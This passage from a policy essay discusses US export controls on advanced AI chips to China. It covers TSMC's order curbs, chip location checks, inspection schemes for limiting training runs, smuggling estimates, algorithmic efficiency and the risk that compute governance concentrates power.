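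TSMC acted within a day, halting affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customers had licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed people. Chinese designers can generally still use its 28 and 40 nm processes for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC also told staff to check customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in Europe or the United States. The list of approved designers includes Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek but no company from mainland China.

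This is probably the strongest part of the rule, because American officials cannot inspect every rented server in Asia, but anyone who wants millions of advanced chips has to order from TSMC or Samsung or compete for SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity. One source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7 nm process until November 19, although Reuters could not establish under what arrangements.

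The rule also hurts companies that have nothing to do with AI. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, notes that 16 and 14 nm are decade-old processes and that the rule threatens supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars. BIS could reduce the damage by licensing these chips quickly. If it doesn't, the designers will have a good reason to move their orders to SMIC, which would increase SMIC's revenue.

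### Checking where chips are

A chip could also report its own location. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of CNAS proposed security features of this kind in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some form of location check.

In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. A server in Singapore could use this to confirm that a chip was not in mainland China, whose nearest point is nearly 2,000 km away. Delaying the answer only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, its owner would have to extract the key and put it in a device near the server.

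Nvidia and AMD design most of the chips that would need this feature, so an agreement between them could cover much of the market. But Chinese customers may refuse to buy chips that report to an American server. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, including location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

Location checks would make smuggling harder but would not detect remote use. If a Chinese developer remotely rented a chip in Malaysia, the check would correctly place the chip there, so the data centre would still have to identify the customer.

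### Verifying a limit on training

A treaty that limited AI training would need inspectors to find forbidden runs. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would visit randomly chosen chips and collect the fingerprints, and the developer would have to show which training run had produced them. Inspectors could repeat small parts of the run to check the developer's claim.

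Random inspection works well if the inspectors know about every chip. If a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspecting 300 chips at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10,000. But if the country never declared those 10,000, inspecting the declared chips will never find them. Inspectors therefore need records of how many chips were made and who received them. Keeping such records is feasible while a few foundries and memory companies supply nearly the whole world, though the inspectors would also have to trace chips sold before the treaty.

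How much compute a treaty would have to monitor depends on its purpose. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that fears superintelligence would cause human extinction, proposed a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor clusters larger than 16 H100s. A cluster just below the American limit for Chinese customers could perform 10^24 operations in about six weeks, so that limit may slow a competitor but is much too loose for such a treaty.

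China would have to agree to inspections, and the export controls make that harder. They push China to build its own supply chain, which would give inspectors more fabs to monitor. They also give Chinese officials reason to suspect that the United States would use information from inspections to find new weaknesses.

### How much gets through

SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If each H100 and its share of the server draws about 1.4 kilowatts, that would be roughly a million chips. Together they would have more computing power than Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 production. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The SemiAnalysis figure may cover several years, and neither estimate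 comes from a direct count. Even so, they suggest that smuggling could be about as important to China as domestic production.

Chips already in China will keep working for years, and new export rules cannot bring them back. Chinese companies lawfully bought large numbers of chips before each tightening of the controls. The controls mainly affect how fast China's stock of chips grows and how soon its owners can replace old ones. This still matters a great deal, because the rest of the world is adding newer chips very quickly.

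The November rule seems to have affected rentals immediately. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators had delayed or cancelled by early December. Some of it may return once BIS grants licences. SemiAnalysis also suggested that Chinese developers might train their models at home and run them in foreign data centres. That would reserve their best domestic clusters for training and make the limit on each foreign data centre less of a problem.

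### What better algorithms change

Compute limits also weaken as developers learn to do more with the same chips. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent gains in capability had come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The AI Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights started at 10^26 operations, so they would not have covered those models.

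Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.2 × 10^25 in two years and 1.6 × 10^24 in four. A cluster just below the November limit would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, about 16 months for 1.2 × 10^25 and two months for 1.6 × 10^24. If BIS keeps the limit at 12 million TPP, the limit will therefore restrict less each year. Lowering it would bring many more ordinary customers under the rule.

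Better algorithms also help the developers with the most compute, as Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). When training needs less compute, more developers can reach the current level of capability, but the largest can use the same improvement to go further. A country with more compute may therefore discover a dangerous capability first and have some time to prepare before others reach it. How long it has depends on the size of its lead and on how quickly others learn its methods.

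Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers have to run many experiments to find a better algorithm, so a shortage of chips slows that work too. This strengthens the case for controls on compute, but only if the results stay secret. A Chinese developer can read a published method, hire someone who knows it or train a model on an American model's answers, without running the original experiments.

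### Who controls the compute

Sastry and colleagues warned that compute governance could concentrate power and invade privacy. A government that can deny chips to a dangerous project can also deny them to a foreign competitor or a political opponent. They recommended exempting small amounts of compute, protecting customers' data and reviewing the controls regularly.

The United States has followed the first recommendation, in that a customer can rent hundreds of chips without reaching the November limit. But it put the rule into force before inviting comments, and the foreign governments affected by the rule had no vote. The exemption for American companies makes the concentration worse because it favours businesses that already own much of the world's AI compute. A Brazilian university that rents from one of them instead of a local company would depend on both that company and the American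 government.

Computing power would be unevenly spread even without the controls, because few companies can afford a large AI cluster. A government could prevent some abuses by publishing its reasons for refusing licences and letting applicants appeal to an independent court. Foreign users would have more protection if several countries made licensing decisions together. However, the countries that make the chips and the chipmaking machines could leave such an agreement and keep producing, while the others would have nowhere else to buy.
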